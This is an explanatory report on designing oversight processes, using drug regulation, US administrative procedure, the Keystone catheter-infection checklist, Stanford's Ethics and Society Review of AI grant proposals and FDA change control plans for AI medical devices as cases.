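# Removing barriers to responsible action while keeping AI oversight effective

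## What oversight prevents and what it costs

An oversight process is a set procedure that lets someone other than the person acting check, approve, monitor or stop an action. An ethics committee reads a research plan before the researchers recruit patients. A drug regulator reviews trial results before a company may sell a pill. Crash investigators examine an accident after it happens. Governments, hospitals and companies now use similar procedures to oversee artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 the US government reviewed new AI models before their release.

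These procedures prevent real harm, but they also delay some useful work, such as a hospital checklist against infections or research that would make AI itself safer. A requirement, delay or legal risk is a roadblock when it stops an action whose benefits exceed its harms. The same requirement can be a roadblock for ninety applicants and the public's only protection against one more whose project would do harm. Whether a process is worth having depends on what its reviewers catch and how much sound work it delays.

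### Checking before and checking after

Prior approval means that an action may not begin until a reviewer agrees to it. Later oversight means checking an action after it has begun, through monitoring, incident reports, audits or liability. Medicines get both, since a regulator approves a drug and can pull it from the market years later. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that prior approval deserves serious consideration for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but it lists several things a government should put in place first.

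Sources define "oversight" differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for measures that operate before or during an AI system's use, and "oversight" for those that operate afterwards or at the level of policy. The later measures they list are correcting wrong decisions, liability for harm, appeals from an automated judgment to a human, and reports of accidents and near misses. They add that spotting a problem prevents nothing unless someone can then intervene, a condition people often overlook.

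One AI system may need checks that work at different speeds. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient. A developer watches for a decline in the system's performance over many patients and retrains it. A compliance officer, working from patient reports, can order that retraining. Gaube and colleagues judge the arrangement by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, a standard that many oversight processes have never had to meet.

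Oversight after an action suits harms that are visible, reversible and small enough for the person responsible to pay for, while prior approval is better for harms that nobody can undo.

### Two errors, and why institutions notice one of them

A reviewer can make a wrongful pass, which lets through something harmful, or a wrongful block, which stops or delays something sound. Researchers have studied these errors most closely in drug regulation, where they use the statistical terms Type I error (approving a drug that does not work) and Type II error (rejecting one that does). For a trial of a given size, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. A regulator could avoid every Type I error by rejecting all drugs, but that would include the ones that work.

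By convention, researchers design drug trials so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and recruit enough patients to give a drug that works about an 80% chance. Medicine took these numbers from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a batch costs a factory money. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what the 2.5% threshold would be if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set it disease by disease. They measured the harm from each error in lost health, using US data on the burden of disease, and included the harm to patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. Then they solved for the trial design with the least expected harm.

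The best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, because patients with almost no prospect of living five years lose little by trying a drug that fails and a great deal by missing one that works. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, stricter than the convention. These figures come from the working paper and depend on its cost model (*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is a later published version). But it is hard to dispute that a single threshold for every disease will be too strict for some patients and too lax for others, so whether the regulator is "too cautious" depends on the disease.

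Institutions face more pressure to avoid harmful approvals than harmful delays. People injured by a bad approval have doctors and lawyers, and an official's signature is on the approval, but most people who die waiting for a drug never learn that it existed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, on a website critical of the agency, includes a story from Henry Miller, a former FDA official, about a supervisor who agreed that the evidence for a drug was compelling but refused to sign the approval. The supervisor worried about something going wrong and said, "Think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Miller's example of a visible mistake is the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which worked against influenza but caused temporary paralysis in a small number of people. *The Invisible Graveyard*, an essay by the commentator Pandolfi, quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner,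 as saying that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings on approvals were too frequent to count.

These are anecdotes from people with a case to make, though they agree with the older complaint in *Drug Evaluations* that the US system puts enormous stress on wrongful approvals and largely ignores wrongful rejections. Wrongful approvals are also better recorded. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a systematic review, cites a figure of under 2% for the share of new FDA approvals between 1950 and 2011 that later ended in withdrawal. Withdrawals undercount wrongful approvals, since a harmful drug can stay on sale with a warning label, but nobody keeps a comparable record of wrongful rejections. There are only estimates, such as Pandolfi's that a three-year delay in approving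 beta blockers, a class of heart drug, caused perhaps 30,000 American deaths. Such estimates are easier to dispute than the injury of a paralysed patient.

This applies to an outside reviewer who answers to the public. A company reviewing its own product has the opposite incentive, because it loses revenue for every month of delay, while people outside the company may bear much of the harm.

### A worked example

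Suppose 100 projects are ready to start. Ninety-five are sound, and each yields 1 unit of benefit a month for 12 months. The other five are harmful, and each does 100 units of harm. If nobody reviews the projects, the sound ones yield 1,140 units of benefit and the harmful ones do 500 units of harm, for a net benefit of 640.

Now suppose reviewers take three months over every project and catch four of the five harmful ones. The sound projects run for nine months and yield 855, and the one harmful project they miss brings the total down to 755, which is still higher than with no review. If the reviewers take six months and catch no more harmful projects, the total falls to 470, which is lower than with no review. Each month of waiting reduces the total by 95 units, nearly as much as one harmful project does.

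The obvious fix is to sort projects into risk tiers, which are classes that get lighter or heavier review according to their expected harm. Reviewers could spend their three months on only the 20 riskiest projects while the other 80 start at once. If all five harmful projects are among the 20 and the reviewers again catch four, the total is 995. If the sorting misses two of the five, those two go ahead without review, the reviewers catch an average of 2.4 of the remaining three, and the total averages 829, which is still higher than if they reviewed every project.

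That ranking depends on the size of the harm. The right-hand column repeats the sums with each harmful project costing 1,000.

| Arrangement | Total if each harm costs 100 | Total if each harm costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 640 | −3,860 |
| Three-month review of all, 4 of 5 caught | 755 | −145 |
| Six-month review of all, 4 of 5 caught | 470 | −430 |
| Three-month review of the 20 riskiest, all 5 among them | 995 | 95 |
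| Three-month review of the 20 riskiest, 2 of 5 missed | 829 | −1,511 |

Tiers work well when harms are moderate and sorting is good. With these numbers, leaky tiers do better than universal review when each harm is below about 146 units, and worse above that. When harms are extreme, tiers with good sorting give the only positive total in the column. A slow review can also be worthwhile if the extra time improves detection. If reviewers took six months and caught all five, the total would be 570 regardless of the size of each harm, which is a poor result in the middle column but would be the best in the right-hand one.

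The same calculation works for oversight that comes later. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over the year, and monitors stop four of the five harmful projects after three months. No sound project is delayed, and the total is 940. If each harm counts as 1,000, the total falls to −860, because even the projects that are stopped do three months of extreme harm first.

The example favors reviewers by assuming that they never reject a sound project outright, so they wrongly block sound projects only by delaying them. It also assumes that everyone knows how many projects are harmful and how much harm each would do, which is what people disagree about in disputes over AI.

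### How procedure piles up

Few oversight processes start out burdensome. A failure comes to light, officials add a step that would have caught it, and the step stays long after everyone has forgotten the failure. Removing the step carries the same lopsided risk as approving a drug, because whoever does it will be blamed for the next accident but not thanked for the hours saved.

Nicholas Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, traces how procedures built up in US administrative law, the rules federal agencies must follow when they act, and compares the build-up to sediment. As written, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required fairly little of an agency making a rule: give notice, take comments, and briefly state the rule's purpose. In the 1960s and 1970s, courts read further duties into it, such as disclosing all the evidence and answering every important comment. Congress added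 laws on open records and open meetings, and in 1980 it created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). President Reagan then made OIRA's approval a condition for major rules, and after 1994 Congress required more analyses. General distrust of government drove most of this, more than any single disaster did. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they can stop an agency from acting at all.

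In a recent example from *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), changing one number in the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and produced a 200-page preamble, although the statute calls for a "concise general statement".

The delay comes partly from bottlenecks, because every required step needs the attention of the same few managers. OIRA has had about four dozen staff to review between 415 and 831 significant actions a year, and Bagley reports that many rules stay there long past the 90-day limit, some for years. Cass Sunstein, who ran the office under President Obama, has defended the waits as a sign that important points still needed discussion, and sometimes they surely are. Courts add a further burden that review times don't capture. About one in three legal challenges to agency action succeeds, so agencies weaken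 rules or spend months preparing them to withstand lawsuits.

The evidence on how much good regulation is lost this way is weaker than the claims made about it. Jason and Susan Yackee counted federal rules over several decades, found the pace fairly brisk, and concluded that procedure had not frozen rulemaking. Bagley replies that the worry concerns the few rules with large economic effects, and that an agency under threat of litigation may issue many weak rules instead of a few strong ones. Both points are fair, but neither side can observe the rules that an unburdened agency would have written. Bagley grants that procedures have benefits and that good evidence on most of them is lacking. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, notes that liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka have nonetheless taken up his argument.

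### Rubber-stamping

A process can also fail by rubber-stamping, which means approving nearly everything without real examination. This is harder to notice than delay, and the review takes time but catches little. In the worked example, a three-month review that catches none of the five harmful projects is worse than no review, leaving a total of 355 instead of 640. If each harmful project does 100 units of harm, reviewers have to catch at least three of the five to justify the wait.

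The approval rate will not show that a reviewer has stopped reading. If 95 of 100 projects are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 95, and one who has stopped reading approves about as many. Few organisations want to run the kind of test that would tell the two apart, such as adding a known bad case to the pile.

Reviewers become less careful over time because most cases are fine, and because managers can measure how many files a reviewer closes more easily than what the reviewer prevents. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a subtler problem in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Auditors who cannot examine the work itself examine the organisation's system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want. The organisation can then pass its audit every year without the work getting any better. Caputo sees a similar problem in the courts,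 where judges check an agency's procedure in place of the substance they cannot follow.

This decay can easily happen in AI oversight. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems in which humans are present "to check a box", because nobody built the system to respond to their judgment. Gaube and colleagues warn of overseers who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it, which gives everyone else an illusion of control. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, draws on Power to go further, proposing that as rules multiply, companies add ethics committees without a veto and spread authority over so many departments that they end up with less control of their AI systems than before. Frimpong presents this as a conjecture and has not tested it, though ethics committees without a veto are familiar.

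### When the barrier is a safeguard

The people who call a rule a barrier are usually the ones who have to comply with it. In *Red Tape*, Herbert Kaufman concedes nearly every complaint about official procedure, including that it is slow, costly, out of date, and blind to local facts. But he also shows how the same rules protect other people by keeping tainted food off the shelves, restraining employers, and getting support to the old and the disabled. Those who must comply also tend to supply the estimates of the burden. Bagley cites research by Thomas McGarity and Ruth Ruttenberg showing that industry forecasts of a regulation's cost have usually been too high, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

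For people without money or connections, a required procedure may be the only way to influence a government decision. In the first years of the Trump administration that took office in 2017, courts repeatedly rebuked agencies for suspending Obama-era rules without following the required procedures, and environmental groups brought some of those cases. Without such "roadblocks", the government would have dropped the protections faster. The worked example doesn't capture this benefit because it adds up units without tracking who receives them. If the 95 sound projects enrich one group and the harmful ones injure another, a higher total does not address the second group's injuries.

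Bagley replies that open procedures mostly reward those who can afford to use them. In a study of ninety US rules on toxic air pollution, industry submitted 81% of the comments and public-interest groups 4%. Before the agency published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many meetings, letters and calls with it as public-interest groups did. So some procedures protect the weak, such as a right of appeal for someone whose benefits an algorithm has cut off, but others do not, such as a comment period that trade associations fill with thousands of technical pages.

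The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022) starts from Barry Bozeman's definition of red tape as rules that remain in force and burden an organisation without serving their purpose. An organisation can simply remove such rules. Most roadblocks need redesign instead, because the requirement that stops a sound project today does serve its purpose in other cases, and abolishing it would let through projects that should be stopped.

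### Five design choices

Redesigns of oversight draw on a fairly small set of parts, which recur in fields as different as hospital research and military procurement. The most basic is the choice of what to review. Reviewers may examine every case, only cases above some threshold, or a whole category once, after which its members can proceed. They may review a product, each change to it, or each use. Any system of tiers also needs someone to sort the cases, and applicants who fill in the risk form themselves have a reason to understate the risk.

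Published criteria let applicants prepare, let outsiders check that similar cases got similar answers, and make it harder for nervous officials to refuse just to protect themselves. The drawback arises where applicants can tailor their work to the test, because a developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to pass them.

The effect of a time limit depends on what happens when it lapses. The action may go ahead by default, fail by default, or keep waiting, as rules do at OIRA. The public bears the risk of a slow reviewer if the default is approval, and the applicant bears it if the default is refusal. Deadlines may also change how people review. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the FDA works to target dates, and in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved close to those dates were more likely to have safety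 problems later. The FDA disputed the finding and prepared a rebuttal, according to the Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. Whether or not the finding holds for drugs, a similar effect is plausible wherever officials set a deadline without adding staff to help meet it.

A waiver is an official decision that a requirement does not apply in a given case, and every rigid rule eventually needs one. It matters who may grant the waiver, because an official who is also responsible for delivering the project on time will find reasons to approve it, while one with no stake in the project has little reason to do anything but refuse. It also matters whether the waiver expires and whether anyone outside the office can read the reasons for it.

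The last choice is what evidence should loosen or tighten review, and designers leave this one unspecified most often. An authority can set a rule in advance that moves a class of cases to a lighter tier after a certain number of clean audits, or back after one serious incident. Without such a rule, review tightens after an accident but doesn't loosen even after ten years without one. A period without accidents is also hard to interpret, because the reviewers may have prevented harm or there may have been none to prevent. Where the possible harm is moderate, officials can find out which by letting a random sample of cases through without review and closely monitoring the results.

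## Ethics review of research: a hospital checklist and Stanford's AI proposals

Research on people needs prior approval because the people who bear the risk seldom gain from the result. Patients can't easily judge how dangerous a study is, and the researchers who can judge it want the data. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to watch the disease run its course. The Belmont Report of 1979 responded to abuses of this kind, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues recount in *ESR* (2021), a paper on a newer form of review. The report set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, which federal agencies turned into a shared regulation called the Common Rule.

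Under the Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB), usually a committee at a university or hospital, must approve most federally funded studies of people before the researchers collect any data. The board reads the plan, weighs the risks to participants and checks that the researchers will obtain informed consent. It can approve the plan, return it with comments or, rarely, reject it. Lower-risk studies face lighter requirements. One experienced member can review a minimal-risk study on the board's behalf (expedited review), the board can waive consent, and some categories, such as anonymous surveys, are exempt. These risk tiers already existed in September 2003, when a team from Johns Hopkins University applied to its IRB to test a safety programme in Michigan's intensive care units.

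### The Keystone project

A central venous catheter is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in the United States, with up to 28,000 deaths. Official advice already told staff to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. The Keystone project, which Pronovost's team ran with the Michigan Health and Hospital Association, tried to make staff follow this advice every time. Intensive care units put the supplies on one cart and used a checklist, and staff stopped any colleague who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Each unit's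 team received its infection count every month.

The analysis covered 103 units in 67 hospitals. At the start, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Within three months after units introduced the programme, the median fell to zero, and it stayed there for the 18 months of follow-up. The mean, which a few units with high rates pull upward, fell from 7.7 to 1.4. After adjusting for hospital size and teaching status, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that the final infection rate was 66% below the starting rate.

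The study had no control group, because every unit wanted the programme and chose its own start date. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no baseline figures, but among the 53 with continuous data the fall was, if anything, larger. Nobody observed whether staff followed the steps. Later controlled research, summarised in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, suggests that the effect was probably real. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, infections in hospitals using the programme fell by more than the general downward trend. Another analysis found that deaths in hospital fell in 95 Keystone hospitals compared with 364 others nearby, though the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant.

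After the results came out, someone complained in writing that the team had gone ahead without ethics approval or patients' consent. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for the US health department, investigated and upheld the complaint on 19 July 2007 (OHRP, 2007). The Johns Hopkins board had seen the project but classed it as exempt under a provision for studies of existing data. That provision could not apply, because the units collected their data after the application, between March 2004 and September 2005, and the project changed how staff treated patients.

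Johns Hopkins had argued that the Michigan hospitals were doing quality improvement, the ordinary work of making care better. OHRP replied that "quality improvement activities can also be research activities", and it was probably right on the law. The team's application listed hypotheses to test, and its journal article called the programme a "study intervention".

OHRP noted in November 2007 that Johns Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend all project activities until its IRB approved them, and had started an audit of its other quality-improvement proposals. OHRP's 2008 letter to the Michigan association says the association told its hospitals not to resume data collection or staff surveys without approval. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande protested in the *New York Times* that Johns Hopkins had to halt the programme in Michigan and its plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island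 (reprinted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*). OHRP's 2007 letters to Johns Hopkins contain no order to stop using the checklist itself. But the infection counts were needed for more than a journal article, because reporting them back to staff was part of the method.

The pause lasted at least two months at Johns Hopkins, where the IRB approved a new application on 4 January 2008. On 14 February OHRP (2008) closed the case, reasoning that the research rules no longer applied because the hospitals now used the checklist purely as clinical care. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. In a public statement, OHRP's acting director, Ivor Pritchard (2008), said that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity". The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research* observed that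 officials had heard the outcry from doctors but had not changed their position much.

### The rule behind the result

The checklist project came under review because it met the Common Rule's definition of research, which covers any systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. OHRP never found the checklist dangerous. Under the rule, an activity's purpose determines whether it needs review, and the risk to patients affects only how heavy that review should be.

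This became clear when Pronovost asked how the rules would apply to the same programme in other states. In July OHRP (2008) answered that hospitals could adopt it without review, since they would be doing so to improve care and not to test whether the programme worked. They would need approval only if someone introduced the programme for research, or altered or controlled it to answer a research question. A hospital can therefore adopt a checklist without testing it and need no permission, but it may need IRB approval if it staggers the start dates across its wards to find out whether the checklist works, although the patients face much the same risk either way.

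One reason to look at purpose is that a doctor who changes care to answer a question may be tempted to keep a patient in the study who would do better outside it. The rules also allowed an expedited review with a waiver, which would have taken the Keystone team little effort. The Johns Hopkins board missed that option, and the mistake was corrected years later with a suspension. Still, such mistakes are easy to make when the definition of research covers hand-washing whenever somebody measures the results.

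In 2015 the government proposed excluding quality-improvement activities from the Common Rule. The final revision, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), took effect in 2018 without the exclusion. The agencies dropped it because its wording would have confused people, according to *Federal Agencies Issue Revised Common Rule*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. *Learning Health Systems and the Revised Common Rule* (2021) finds that the confusion persists and proposes excluding only minimal-risk quality-improvement projects. That exclusion would have covered Keystone, by OHRP's own account of the risk.

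The revision did not remove the cause, and hospitals have found ways around it. At Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, the IRB decided that a project to reduce catheter infections was not human-subjects research. *Sustaining Improvements in CLABSI Reduction in a Pediatric Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* notes that the project neither randomised patients nor compared therapies. *Eliminating Central Line Associated Bloodstream Infections in Pediatric Oncology Patients* describes how another children's hospital sent a similar project to a separate quality-improvement committee, with the IRB's agreement. Both arrangements spare a team the full IRB process. But if a project must avoid comparisons to stay out of review, hospitals have a reason to skip them and so learn less from their own changes.

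### Stanford's review of AI proposals

The Common Rule, the regulation applied to the hospital hygiene checklist, doesn't cover most AI research, because a study of an algorithm usually has no human subject in the legal sense. Even when a study does have one, the rule tells institutional review boards (IRBs) not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. The *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the Stanford Ethics and Society Review's instructions to applicants, quotes this clause in full. For example, an IRB can ask how a team building a stress sensor treats its volunteers, but not what employers might later do with the sensor.

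Stanford faculty set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to cover this gap. They attached it to grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), because researchers who don't need IRB approval still need funding. Other funders also ask about a project's effects on society, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that their wording emphasizes public benefit and gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme was closer to the ESR. Its applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and outside experts screened proposals in line for funding, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains.

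Stanford applicants add a statement of about one page to their proposal. For each risk to society, they name a principle that researchers in their field should follow and say what they will do in their own design. The designers added the questions about principles and design after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely. HAI first picks the proposals it wants to fund on merit, and the panel reviews only those. At least two faculty members, one from a nearby field and one from a different discipline, read each proposal, write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the worrying cases.

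All applicants receive the comments, but only some have to answer them. The chairs handle that exchange by email or in a meeting, and HAI releases the money when the exchange is over. If the two sides cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

One large proposal was for AI tutors. The panel asked whose data the tutors would learn from, whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether tutors rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The panel approved the project after the researchers committed to designing the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, testing them with diverse groups of students, and working with experts on educational equity.

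### What the evaluation measured

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) to respond to its comments, and it eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran the scheme, then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and had people from outside the ESR's faculty interview 16 of them. Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects answered the survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said that it had influenced the design of their project. That percentage is imprecise because there were so few respondents. *Ethics and society review*, the later journal version, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

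The interviews were less encouraging. Four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change they had made, and for two of them the change was large. One engineering team working on sensors in buildings considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape work that had barely begun. Five saw no effect, and the last said the comments concerned data the team had already collected.

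These are researchers' own reports about a process tied to a funder they may want to apply to again. The study had no comparison group that went without the review and no record of how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand. Some had applied partly because the ESR existed. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. The review documents provide a better measure. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised at least one risk that the applicants had not mentioned. This is good evidence that researchers overlook risks, but it doesn't show that they acted on the panel's comments, and 18 of those 26 projects had no obligation to reply.

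By November 2024 the scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, its leaders told the US National Science Foundation in a submission from Stanford HAI (2024). They found a risk of bias in 80% of HAI projects and of deliberate misuse in 61%. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000, again with a one-page ESR statement, and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, with a deadline in August 2026, kept both the statement and that criterion. The submission gives no figures on how many projects changed or what became of them.

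### Whether advice is enough

Supporters of this kind of review hope that a light, early and advisory process keeps most of the benefit of a strict one. There is fairly good evidence that the process is light. One team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its own technology, and no interviewee wanted a shorter statement, though nearly all said they had no time for a heavier process. Starting early also seems to matter, as the researcher who had already collected the data found. But the claim that the process keeps most of the benefit is a guess, because nobody has put the same proposals through a stricter review or followed the projects to see what harm they did.

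The ESR is not purely advisory either. Researchers answer the panel because HAI withholds their funding until they do. Among those whose proposals the panel approved without asking for a reply, 37% said they would take part again only if required. Some of them would skip a voluntary review, probably those who had thought least about the risks.

The ESR has no power to reject projects, and a determined researcher can exploit that. The team with the stress sensor at first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, the team explained how it would protect its data but not what would happen once a company sold the product. It eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper. The panel thought this appropriate to the risk, and it may have been, but a paragraph in a journal will not deter an employer who wants to monitor staff.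 At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects in the first year.

Researchers' commitments also need checking after approval. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that advance approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers and needs a later review to complement it. Bernstein and colleagues planned to revisit each project's commitments in its annual report. Under the 2026 call, grant holders are to submit a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call does not mention the commitments.

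Most researchers in the survey thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. In the interviews, some engineers worried that fear of possible harms would block research on important questions, including the harms themselves. A medical researcher doubted that a board should have this authority when it faces no consequences for approving something that later does damage. Both worries have some merit for projects like the AI tutors, where the harm is moderate and a school can stop using the product. Advice suits such cases because the problem is usually that the researchers overlooked something.

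It is much less suited to the rare dangerous project. One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing its ESR statement that others could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help. A less scrupulous team could have taken the idea to another funder. Bernstein and colleagues cite that freedom in answering the charge that the ESR threatens academic freedom. A veto at HAI would not stop researchers from going elsewhere, so a power to refuse such work would have to apply whoever funds it.

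## Medical devices: approving planned changes in advance

Stanford's panel could only advise researchers, but the FDA can keep a medical device off the market. Software that diagnoses or monitors patients usually counts as a device. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains that a device's route to market depends on its risk and novelty. The most common route is premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the "predicate"). A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, while the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

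Authorisation covers the device as the FDA reviewed it. After a 510(k) clearance, the maker must apply again before making a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule is stricter for devices with full premarket approval, where almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplementary application.

This works well enough for a hip implant, which seldom changes. But makers improve AI software by retraining the model on new data, and each retraining may alter the result for any patient. If every retraining needs a new application, the maker has a reason to batch improvements or leave a known weakness unfixed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns of bottlenecks that keep improvements from patients. However, an unreviewed retraining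 can make a device worse, and after enough of them the software in the hospital may have little in common with what the FDA examined. This problem affects a growing number of products. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the number of authorised AI devices at fewer than 100 in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025.

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance, and Congress wrote this into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the federal food and drug statute. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and explains how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Reviewers still approve the changes before they are made, but they do so in a single review.

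Section 515C (*Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* in the U.S. Code) contains two safeguards. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't win approval for a weak product by promising to fix it. A competitor who wants to show equivalence must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not the version the first maker later changed under its plan. Otherwise, a change that no reviewer had examined could become the standard for the next company's device.

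### What goes into a plan

The FDA published final guidance on plans for changes to AI devices in December 2024. Most of the guidance is recommendations, but the statute and FDA quality rules behind it are binding. A plan has three parts.

The first describes the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another brand of scanner, or adding a patient's age as an input. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same update, and whether software will install changes automatically or a person will decide. All the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

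The second part is the protocol for making and testing each change. It covers where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn about the update. The developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and compares the new version with both the original and the previous version. Comparing it only with the previous version would not be enough, because a device could lose a little accuracy at every update and still pass each time.

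In the third part, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how one change affects another, and what happens if all of them go ahead.

If a new version fails its test, the maker records the failure and does not release it. The maker may retest only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. A maker that releases the change anyway, or skips a step in the protocol, is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new application, so the maker can't lower the pass mark after seeing the results without asking the FDA.

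If the FDA and the maker can't agree on the plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, Healthcare Dive reported. The same report quotes an FDA official, Jessica Paulsen, as saying in late 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, meaning one that continues to learn in use. The guidance leaves room for such devices, but at that point, when a company made a change under a plan, its staff still built the new version, tested it and decided to release it.

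Some lawyers think the FDA's limits are too strict. In 2024, the agency proposed a similar policy for all types of devices, which was still a draft in May 2026. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) cites an example from that draft in which the FDA considered a change involving hospital arrhythmia alarms unsuitable for a plan, although the change did not seem likely to add any new risk. The complaint is reasonable for that example. However, the FDA has to judge each change before it exists, and the more loosely a plan describes a change, the less the reviewer knows about what they are approving.

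### A change made under a plan

Fibresolve is a program that reads CT scans of the lungs for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that doctors struggle to distinguish from some 200 others. It outputs either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". Its maker, Imvaria, applied in June 2022, and the FDA granted the De Novo request in January 2024, after 562 days according to the dates in RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*. We can't infer much about the usual wait from one novel device. A second application would probably have gone faster, since the FDA had by then created a category for the product.

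Imvaria made the change to version 2 without a second application because the FDA had authorised a plan for it along with the device. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom are affiliated with Imvaria, describe the update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 adds a second neural network of a different type, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). If the breathing test is missing, the software uses version 1.

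The plan required version 2 to meet the same statistical endpoints as the original. In the published analysis, sensitivity (the share of IPF patients it flags) had to be above 30%, and specificity (the share of other patients it leaves unflagged) above 80%. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning the data had to rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points on either measure. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients from the original study. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

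| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All scans: IPF patients flagged, of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| All scans: other patients wrongly flagged, of 217 | 29 | 26 |
| Scans with slices of 3 mm or less: IPF patients flagged, of 40 | 22 | 23 |
| Scans with slices of 3 mm or less: other patients wrongly flagged, of 97 | 17 | 15 |

The lower two rows matter most because the device is labeled only for scans of that quality. On those scans, version 2 found one more patient with the disease and raised two fewer false alarms. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues correctly call the gain modest and not statistically significant.

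The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, so the plan protects patients from a much worse device without guaranteeing them a better one. Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. If the two versions had swapped results, the new one would have found three fewer patients, and the interval would have run from a loss of 9.1 to a gain of 1.2. The new version would still have passed.

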